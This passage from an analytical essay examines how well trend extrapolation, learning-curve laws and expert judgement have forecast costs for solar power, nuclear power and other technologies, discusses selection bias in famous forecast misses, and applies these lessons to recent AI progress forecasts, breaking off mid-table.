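The τ comes from the new shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 30 if m is 5 and about 13 if m is 33. The longer record cuts the typical error by about a third.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain this by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs the following year, so that good and bad years tend to come in runs. With this adjustment, the errors of all 53 technologies fitted a single predicted distribution. The fit is less impressive because they chose 63% to match those same errors, although that one number had to fit the errors at 20 horizons.

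Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than the rule predicted, the opposite of what happened with the IEA's solar power forecasts. However, there were fewer of these longer-range forecasts to test.

Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, so their trends are harder to extrapolate. According to the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted, a cost that falls by 10% a year typically strays from its trend by about 10% in any one year, and a cost that falls by 40% a year strays by about 40%.

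### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 years of price changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated that μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is then

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30.

The expected squared error is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/33), or 0.29. Allowing for shocks that recur raises it to 0.53, which gives a standard deviation of 0.73. About 95% of outcomes should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast. Because the errors are in logarithms, this range extends a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.73), or about 4.2, in either direction. The next table shows the same calculation for three years, in 2013 dollars.

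| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By late 2023 the price was 12.8 cents, or roughly 10 cents in 2013 dollars, which was a third of the central forecast but within the forecast range. Without the allowance for recurring shocks, the range would have been 10 to 87 cents, with the actual price right at the lower edge.

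For some technologies the range is too wide to be useful. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57% a year on average, with a K of 0.83. Sequencing a genome cost about $5,000 in late 2013, and the same method gives a central forecast of about $4 for 2022. The actual cost was about $540, well over a hundred times the forecast. That is still inside the 95% range, which runs from about a tenth of a cent to $15,000.

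Unlike Lindy's law, this model includes no probability that a trend will end. If a trend bends, the change counts as a run of bad shocks. Farmer and Lafond's data include several such bends, which contributed to the errors they measured.

### Calendar time or cumulative production

Farmer and Lafond's rule is a general form of Moore's law, in which a cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Its main rival is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacturing in 1936. Under Wright's law, a cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

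cost ∝ (cumulative production)^ω.

For solar panels ω is about −0.38, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77.

The choice between the two laws matters for policy. If making more of a technology lowers its cost, a government can make it cheaper by buying more of it. If costs fall over time whatever anyone does, the government only has to wait.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on yearly production alone did worse over short horizons. Combining two explanations in one rule didn't improve the forecasts. A rule that used both time and cumulative production fitted past costs well, but its extra parameter had mostly captured noise, and it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues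 dropped it from the comparison.

The simple rules had large errors too. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. That range shows only the expected size of the error, so the actual cost could easily fall outside it.

François Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Their forecasts from Wright's law used the actual figures for future production, which no real forecaster has, yet were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law. The two sets of forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

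The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why this might happen. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law implies that costs also fall at a steady rate, ω × r, where ω is the exponent in Wright's law. For solar panels, ω was −0.380 and r was 0.318 in logarithms. Their product is −0.121, the same as the yearly rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

A running total also smooths out the ups and downs of yearly production. By their formula, if production grows by about 10% a year and that growth typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. The data therefore seldom contain the booms and slumps that would show which law is right. The Second World War caused a large boom, and according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, a study of wartime production found that higher demand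 did lower prices, but that the two laws predicted about equally well.

Wright's law also doesn't specify whose production to count. Factories in one country may or may not learn from those in another. For electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, *The structure of technological learning* shows that different reasonable assumptions about this lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production.

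#### What happens when deployment slows

Moore's law and Wright's law will give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. For solar electricity in 2050, Baumgärtner and Farmer get a central forecast of $8 per megawatt-hour with Moore's law, and $12 to $15 with Wright's law under plausible deployment scenarios.

The slowdown may have begun. If the world installs 600 GW of solar power a year from 2026, about the average the IEA expects, total installations will roughly double by the end of 2030. Under Lafond's estimates, Wright's law implies that panels will be 24% cheaper by then, and Moore's law implies 45%. But this gap is no larger than the typical five-year error of either law, so solar prices alone are unlikely to show by 2030 which law forecasts better.

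### Experts against extrapolation

Researchers also forecast costs by expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for low, central and high estimates. The specialists usually choose the low and high estimates so that the true cost has a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it. If they judge their uncertainty correctly, about one outcome in ten should fall outside the range.

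*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. It also tested forecasts from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data available at the time. The experts' ranges missed the actual cost much more often than the models' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

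For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost, meaning they underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and markets were changing across the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests, because the same changes affected them all.

The researchers caution against concluding that models generally beat experts, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one of the institutes involved. The comparison covered few technologies, over ten years at most. Experts may also be the only source of forecasts for a technology too new to have cost data.

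Expert forecasts of other energy costs have also been too high. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half what specialists had predicted in 2015. For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts. A curve fitted through them reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market had already reached in 2024.

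The battery paper recommends Wright's law instead, with costs falling 28% for each doubling of cumulative production, and forecasts $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Reaching that price would take only four doublings, or about six years if production kept growing by 60% a year, as it has been. The forecast therefore makes sense only if growth slows a great deal. Using Wright's law to predict the price in a given year still requires a forecast of production.

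Some bad forecasts start from an outdated price. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that most of the UN climate panel's scenarios have higher solar costs than their own forecast, and that many overstate what solar power costs today. After they corrected the starting costs, most of the scenarios agreed well with their central forecast. The modellers had apparently assumed a reasonable rate of progress but applied it to an old price. Extrapolating from the latest cost avoids this mistake, which may partly explain why such a crude method is hard to beat.

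Baumgärtner and Farmer also report that renewable energy costs have so far usually stayed within the 95% ranges of the statistical forecasts. This is encouraging, but the ranges are wide, and the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. J. Doyne Farmer wrote or co-wrote most of the studies that favour extrapolation, and several of them use much of the same data.

### Costs that left their trend

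Costs can stop falling even after decades of decline. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the cost of building American coal power stations fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1970 would have had almost 70 years of data and still have been wrong about the direction of costs for the next two decades.

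McNerney and colleagues also show how splitting a cost into parts can reveal a limit on how far it can fall. The price of coal has fluctuated for more than a century with no long-term trend. Even if coal power stations became much cheaper to build, the cost of fuel would keep the price of their electricity from falling very far.

Baumgärtner and Farmer apply the same idea to wind power. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. Suppose the turbines and everything else each cost $50 at first. The total falls by 2% in the first year, but after 30 years the turbines cost about $15 and the total is falling by only 0.9% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect no such minimum for solar power, because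 the costs of the panels and the other investment costs have both fallen by about 12% a year.

This method combines extrapolation with some knowledge of the mechanism, so it can predict a bend in the total cost before the bend is clear in the data. It still assumes that the cost of each part will follow its past trend. A cheaper way of installing turbines, for example, would break that assumption and lower the floor on the total cost.

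Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching cargo into space has followed Wright's law closely, but that around 2010 it began falling faster with each doubling. The paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the amount of cargo keeps growing at its average rate since 2010.

### Quantities other than cost

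These studies deal almost entirely with the unit cost of products, usually over a few decades, and only where someone kept recording it. The product can also change over time. A television today is far better than an early one, so the fall in its price understates the progress.

The results for cost don't automatically carry over to performance. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year. Extending that trend from 2005 would have correctly predicted that transistors would keep getting cheaper, but extending the trend in clock frequency would have given a badly wrong forecast.

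Deployment also seems harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond found that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential, and they pointed out that extending nuclear power's growth from 1980 would have greatly overestimated its later output. They still extended the trend for solar energy, which had grown by an average of 42.5% a year for 30 years, and calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that growth continued. They offered this projection as a point of comparison, without error bars.

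Solar capacity grew more slowly than the extrapolated 42.5% a year. The world had 386 GW at the end of 2017, and growth at that rate would have brought the total to about 6,600 GW by the end of 2025. The actual total was about 2,800 GW. Extrapolating from 2013 therefore underestimated how far solar panel prices would fall and overestimated how much capacity people would install.

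## How the choice of cases biases the lesson

The statistical studies cover dozens of technologies, but people arguing about forecasts usually cite a few famous cases, which tend to be famous because the forecast was badly wrong. For decades the IEA projected total energy demand fairly accurately in the same reports in which it got solar power wrong, but no well-known chart shows the accurate demand projections.

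Sceptics conclude that famous precedents are very weak evidence about the next trend. Measuring how often fast trends beat their forecasts requires knowing how many were forecast and how many of those did better. A list of famous cases includes only some of the trends that did better and leaves out the total number forecast. A writer could find five good examples whether forecasters underestimated nine fast trends in ten or one in ten.

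### How a set of cases becomes misleading

The most obvious bias comes from picking cases by their outcome, which can affect statistical samples as well as anecdotes. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. These included crude oil, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. They applied this test to each technology's whole record, including the years they later used to score forecasts. They would have dropped a technology whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back, even though a forecaster halfway through would have seen a promising trend. The exclusion suited their purpose of studying improving technologies, but it probably makes trends look steadier than they would have looked at the time.

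The choice of quantity matters too, as it did with transistor counts and clock frequency. Nuclear power can look stagnant or growing between 1990 and 2005, depending on the measure. Figures in *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, a different body from the IEA), show that the number of reactors rose by 6% and their total capacity by 15%. Operators also kept the reactors running for more of the year, so the electricity they produced rose by nearly 40%.

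Changing the start date can reverse a trend's direction. McNerney and colleagues found that the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose more than half by 2006.

| Period | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1902 to 1970 | −3.3% |
| 1902 to 2006 | −1.8% |
| 1970 to 2006 | +1.3% |

Coal power rarely appears in lists of precedents, although its cost fell for 68 years. More than half of the fall up to 1970 came from better efficiency. The earliest plants converted less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by about 1960 the average plant converted roughly a third. Efficiency then stopped improving, about ten years before the total cost started rising. Most of that rise came from construction costs, so the end of the efficiency gains was a sign that the fall in cost would slow, but not that costs would rise.

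The lesson also depends on which forecast a writer compares with the outcome. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, lists successive forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. The forecast was 40 GW when made in 1962, 150 GW in 1970 and 102 GW in 1974. North America had 56 GW in 1980, most of it in the United States. Nuclear power looks like a technology that beat expectations if the writer quotes the 1962 forecast, but like a failure if the writer quotes the one from 1970.

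The EIA is known for underestimating shale, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's international forecasts for 2000 were generally too high for oil, natural gas and renewable energy. Surveys have a similar selection problem, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that researchers who answer surveys about when human-level AI will arrive probably already take the idea seriously. In one well-known survey, only 31% replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run.

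Finally, some trends drop out because nobody kept measuring them. Chemicals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, and many of those records stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Many of these chemicals, such as polyethylene and benzene, are made from oil, and the price of crude quadrupled between December 1973 and February 1974. The records therefore end just before a shock that could have broken many of the trends at once. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results barely change when they leave out some of the data, but that check can't show what happened in the missing years.

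### Ten misses can be one mistake

If each yearly edition of a forecast were independently as likely to be too high as too low, ten editions would all miss on the same side only 0.2% of the time (2 in 1,024). But successive editions usually share assumptions. Suppose the error in edition i is

error_i = s + e_i,

where s comes from an assumption that every edition uses and e_i is specific to that edition. Let s and the ten values of e_i come independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. All ten errors are positive only if every e_i is greater than −s. Since the curve is symmetrical, −s follows it too, so this requires −s to be the smallest of eleven numbers, any of which is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance is 1/11. The chance of ten negative errors is the same, so the editions all miss on one side with a probability of 2/11, or 18%. That is about 90 times the figure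 for independent errors, and it rises further if the shared part is larger than the others.

Long streaks are therefore easy to find. If agencies with no overall bias each published ten such forecasts for 200 unrelated trends, about 18 trends would have ten underpredictions in a row, and another 18 would have ten overpredictions. Someone who collected only the underpredictions would have many examples to support the claim that forecasters always underestimate technology.

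French forecasts of electricity demand are an example of a shared assumption. According to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, official forecasters in 1964 expected demand to double every ten years and reach 410 terawatt-hours in 1985. The actual figure was 303. The report that launched France's main reactor programme in 1973 forecast 750 terawatt-hours for 2000, about 75% too high. By the end of the 1970s, demand was plainly not following the doubling rule, but later reports in the series still projected 158 GW of nuclear capacity for 2000. France had 63 GW in 2007.

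Different forecasters can also make the same error. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compared several models from the early 1970s that predicted total US energy demand in 2000. All the predictions were far too high because none of the models had allowed for the oil price shocks. Counting each model as a separate failure would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

The IEA's solar projections are also weak evidence about technology in general. The agency repeatedly assumed that growth depended on new government support, so its many editions are closer to one case than to many independent ones. Its earlier underestimates were still a good reason to expect the next edition to be too low, as long as the agency kept that assumption.

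### Technologies that forecasters overestimated

#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power in the mid-1970s looked much like solar power did in the 2010s. World capacity was 7 GW in 1965, and Goodman and Krymm expected it to reach 92 GW in 1975, which implies growth of 29% a year. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and they calculated that fuel for a nuclear plant would cost at most a quarter as much as fuel oil. The table compares the IAEA's "most likely" estimates from 1974 with the actual figures.

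| Year | Estimate from 1974 | Actual | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 GW | 134 GW | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 663 GW | 247 GW | 2.7 |
| 1990 | 1,350 GW | 319 GW | 4.2 |
| 2000 | 3,600 GW | 350 GW | 10.3 |

The IAEA's figure for 2000 implied that growth would slow to about 16% a year from 1975, little more than half the earlier rate, but capacity actually grew by 5.5% a year. The US Atomic Energy Commission's lowest estimate for the United States in 2000 was 850 GW, nearly nine times the actual 98 GW. Goodman and Krymm mentioned that financing, licensing and public opposition could slow construction, but kept the forecast of 3,600 GW.

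The forecasts improved slowly. In 1985 the IAEA still expected 502 to 702 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, and it kept lowering its long-range forecasts for the next 15 years. Its low estimate from 2000 was almost exactly right for 2005. Its forecasts then rose again, and in 2008 it projected 473 to 748 GW for 2030. The world had 371.5 GW at the end of 2023, according to Power Technology, almost exactly what it had in 2007.

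#### Fusion

According to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, the physicist David Rose said in 1968 that full-scale development of fusion power could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between 1993 and 2003. No fusion plant was supplying a grid by 2003, and none is today.

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) uses statements from 45 publications to estimate how far away researchers thought fusion was. The estimate was 19.3 years in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023, which implies arrival in about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date therefore slipped by almost three decades between 1993 and 2013, then stayed the same over the next ten years.

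This is weak evidence that the forecasts have become reliable. About a dozen of the statements that Takeda and colleagues count as forecasts are versions of the old joke that fusion is always 30 or 50 years away. The researchers even count a book written to dispel that idea as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda is also chief strategist at a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo.

#### Driverless cars

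In 2016 Ford announced that it would be carrying passengers commercially in cars without steering wheels by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither forecast came true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks began publishing predictions with dates attached in January 2018, partly in response to expectations like these. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he recalls that people feared truck-driving jobs were about to disappear.

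Driverless cars have since arrived, on a smaller scale. By September 2026, Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Someone listing failed technologies in 2022 might have included driverless cars, but would probably call them late now. Similarly, a fusion veteran writing in Physics Today remembers people joking that electric rocket engines were always 30 years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use them.

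Fusion and driverless cars are evidence against the claim that forecasters are generally too cautious about technology. They are weaker evidence about trends already under way, because the forecasts for them were about when each technology would first work, and there was no long record of growth to extend. Nuclear power and coal-fired electricity are more comparable to solar power.

### What a biased sample can still show

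A biased sample of cases can still refute a universal claim. The IEA's solar projections and the IAEA's nuclear estimates are counterexamples to the claim that official forecasts soon correct themselves, however they came to attention. Clock frequency and coal power refute the claim that trends never stop. Internet adoption is a counterexample to the claim that a fitted S-curve reveals the ceiling. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but, as Fisher and Severini point out, about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

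This reply works only against claims that something always or never happens, which careful forecasters seldom make. One counterexample can't show whether official forecasters usually correct their errors within, say, five years.

Individual cases can also show how a forecast goes wrong, and the overlooked cases help test such explanations. The Physics Today piece suggests that optimism drives predictions about a technology until it gets past its early, exploratory stage. This fits fusion, driverless cars and the EIA's 1990 solar forecast, which was ten times too high. But it doesn't fit nuclear power, which was past that stage when the IAEA made its worst forecast, as the world was about to have 200 working reactors.

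Costs may explain why solar power kept growing while nuclear power stalled. Solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, while American reactors became more expensive. A forecaster comparing only the growth in capacity would have missed this. Still, two technologies can only suggest the explanation, and testing it would require a sample of technologies chosen without regard to their outcomes.

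### Building a fairer set of cases

A fairer reference class selects trends using only what people knew at the time of the forecast. For example, a trend might qualify once someone has measured five years of steady growth or improvement and an organisation has published a forecast of the same quantity at least five years ahead. Every trend that qualifies stays in, including those that later disappointed or that people stopped measuring.

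The forecasts should be the ones people published, with their original dates and assumptions, rather than later recollections or jokes. Whoever compiles the set of cases should also decide in advance when to score the forecasts, because the verdict on those about driverless cars, for example, depends on the year they are scored.

Related trends should count once. Shale oil and shale gas depended on the same drilling methods, so they are one case. The oil shock of 1973–74 contributed to the errors in forecasts of US energy demand and helped discourage airlines from buying supersonic aircraft. Treating those two failures as wholly independent would give the oil shock too much weight.

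The table applies the example rule to the five cases, and adds nuclear power.

| Trend | Does it qualify? | Direction of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Yes | Far too low for two decades |
| Shale oil | From about 2014, after five years of growth | Too low, by 22% for 2019 |
| Clock frequency | Yes | Far too low in 1989, far too high by 2001 |
| Airliner speed | No, for lack of published speed forecasts | – |
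| Sequencing cost | From about 2006 | Somewhat too optimistic |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Too low in the early 1960s, then far too high |

Four of the five cases remain, though shale loses its most striking forecast errors because the EIA made those forecasts when US oil output had barely begun to grow. The Concorde forecasts drop out because they were about sales rather than speed. The comparison of sequencing costs with Moore's law also drops out, because nobody had published Moore's law as a forecast of sequencing costs.

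The remaining cases are mixed. Solar power and shale oil beat their forecasts, while sequencing fell somewhat short. Forecasts for clock frequency and nuclear power started too low, rose as the trends continued, and ended much too high. Someone listing underestimated technologies in 2001 could well have included clock frequency.

This tally is only an illustration, because anyone who writes such a rule now already knows how these cases turned out. Five cases are also far too few to estimate a rate. If half of all qualifying trends beat their forecasts, an estimate from five independent cases has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for fifty cases. A better test would be to choose an old volume of forecasts without looking at the results, then score every trend in it that met the rule.

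## Whether the precedents apply to AI

People who cite solar power or clock frequency in an argument about AI are relying on the forecasting records of other technologies. AI now has a short forecasting record of its own.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report, usually called "Biological Anchors", that became the best-known AI forecast of its time. She used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then estimated when developers would have that much computation. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

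Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with later figures from Epoch AI. The important quantity is effective computation, which is raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective computation growth.

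The time needed to multiply effective computation by 10¹², roughly the distance her forecast had to cover, is

12 / log₁₀ g,

where g is the yearly growth factor. That comes to 22 years if g is 3.6 and 12 years if g is 10.7.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She lowered the figure, partly because researchers had been working directly on that test, so progress elsewhere might be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and this task was easy. She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

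Nobody can check the 2050s date yet, so only her inputs have proved wrong so far. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, it gives a median of 2030.

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the actual results. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The starting scores below use the results of OpenAI's o3 model where those were higher.

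| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
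| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast was about 7 points too low on average. Most of that gap came from Cybench, where some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The revenue forecast was much worse, partly because it started from an outdated figure. But even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

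The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so their good benchmark forecasts don't show that forecasters in general had caught up. But respondents who expected this to happen after 2030 forecast about as well.

By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project, which wrote it, found in early 2026 that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that companies would reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Revenue was again the exception, with OpenAI making about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

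In January, Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks the forecast looked too low, and in February she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence.

Her revised forecast was above the trend. Doubling every 4.3 months, the faster of the recent estimates, would take the time horizon from the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February to about 60 hours in December. Reaching 100 hours by then would require doubling every 3.3 months. METR's public series stopped in May, so it can't show which of her forecasts was better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

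The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, has a longer record. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals don't show whether the wrong predictions expected too much progress or too little.

### Have forecasters already corrected themselves?

Forecasters who learn from a bias usually change their method. Anyone who then adjusts their new forecasts for the old bias corrects for it twice. Suppose results used to be B times the forecasts, and the new method's forecasts are c times as high as the old method's. Results should now be B/c times the forecasts, so multiplying a new forecast by B makes it c times too high.

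Correcting the inputs to Davidson's model moved its median date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Subtracting another 13 years because the model had been 13 years too late would count the same correction twice and give a date of 2017, which has already passed without human-level AI.

A forecaster can check whether a bias remains by running the current method on the data available a few years ago. If the forecasts are still lower than the actual results, the method needs further correction. This check works badly for people who forecast by judgement, because they can't forget what happened next.

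The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts towards slower progress, and the revision soon looked wrong. Its members lengthened their timelines during 2025. In early 2026 they calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. They also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted.

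Then, in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

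That reversal resembles the EIA's record on gas, which it overpredicted for years and then underpredicted for a long time. It also shows how much a forecast can depend on one recent surprise. METR's estimate influenced the new dates more than any other single factor, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

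#### A worked example

Suppose an AI measure stands at 50 and a forecaster expects it to reach 100 in a year, but past results were twice what this forecaster predicted. Correcting fully for that record doubles the forecast to 200. Correcting halfway on a logarithmic scale multiplies it by √2, to about 141.

| Correction | Forecast | Progress continues, old bias remains (result 200) | Progress continues, bias already fixed (result 100) | Progress stalls (result 50) |
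|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 | Exact | 2 times too high | 4 times too high |
| Half | 141 | 29% too low | 41% too high | 2.8 times too high |
| None | 100 | 50% too low | Exact | 2 times too high |

If p is the chance that the old bias remains and q is the chance of a stall, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error in logarithms is

100 × 2^(p − q).

With p at 50% and q at 20%, that gives 123, which is less than the half correction. The half correction is best only if p exceeds q by 50 percentage points, and the full correction is best only if the forecaster is certain that the old bias remains. Solar forecasts for 2026 were close to the case in the last column, so raising them made them worse.

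The correction should also depend on what is being forecast. The 2025 survey's forecast of AI revenue was too low by a factor of 1.9, which is some reason to raise revenue forecasts, though one year is weak evidence. The survey gives hardly any reason to raise forecasts of benchmark scores.

### What the recent fall in loss implies

The most striking new evidence on pace concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure it by the loss,

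L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of pieces of text in a test set and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this measure for the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, it fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. The data cover only 13 models, few of which came out after the break.

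This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer output, which loss doesn't measure.

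The fall may also be a one-time catch-up. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future than the latest pace. It is roughly twice the old pace but less than a third of the new one. The 2025 rush in solar installations required the same kind of averaging.

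There is some doubt about the measurement too. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it acknowledges that the test set is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Even if the acceleration is real, it is little evidence of when progress will stop. The cost of sequencing a genome was still falling steeply a few months before it levelled off. A real acceleration is evidence against a slowdown that has already begun, because the percentage growth rate on a single logistic curve only ever falls. But it could equally be the start of a new S-curve with its own ceiling. Loss has a lower limit, since even a perfect predictor could not guess every line of code. Nobody has published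 how close OpenAI's models are to that limit.

The break is more useful as a warning against extrapolating the old trend. A forecaster who projected the slow fall of 2022–2025 forward would have been badly wrong within a year, however well the line fitted the earlier data.

### AI beside the five older cases

The table compares AI with the older cases on features that helped to decide how long they continued.

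| | Who pays | What gets worse with each step | Earlier substitutes | Role of policy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Developers, often with state support | Value of midday power | None that clearly rescued the trend | Large | Deployment |
| Shale | Oil and gas producers | Quality of drilling sites | New fields and layers | Small | Output |
| Clock frequency | Buyers of chips | Heat | CMOS circuits | Small | Performance |
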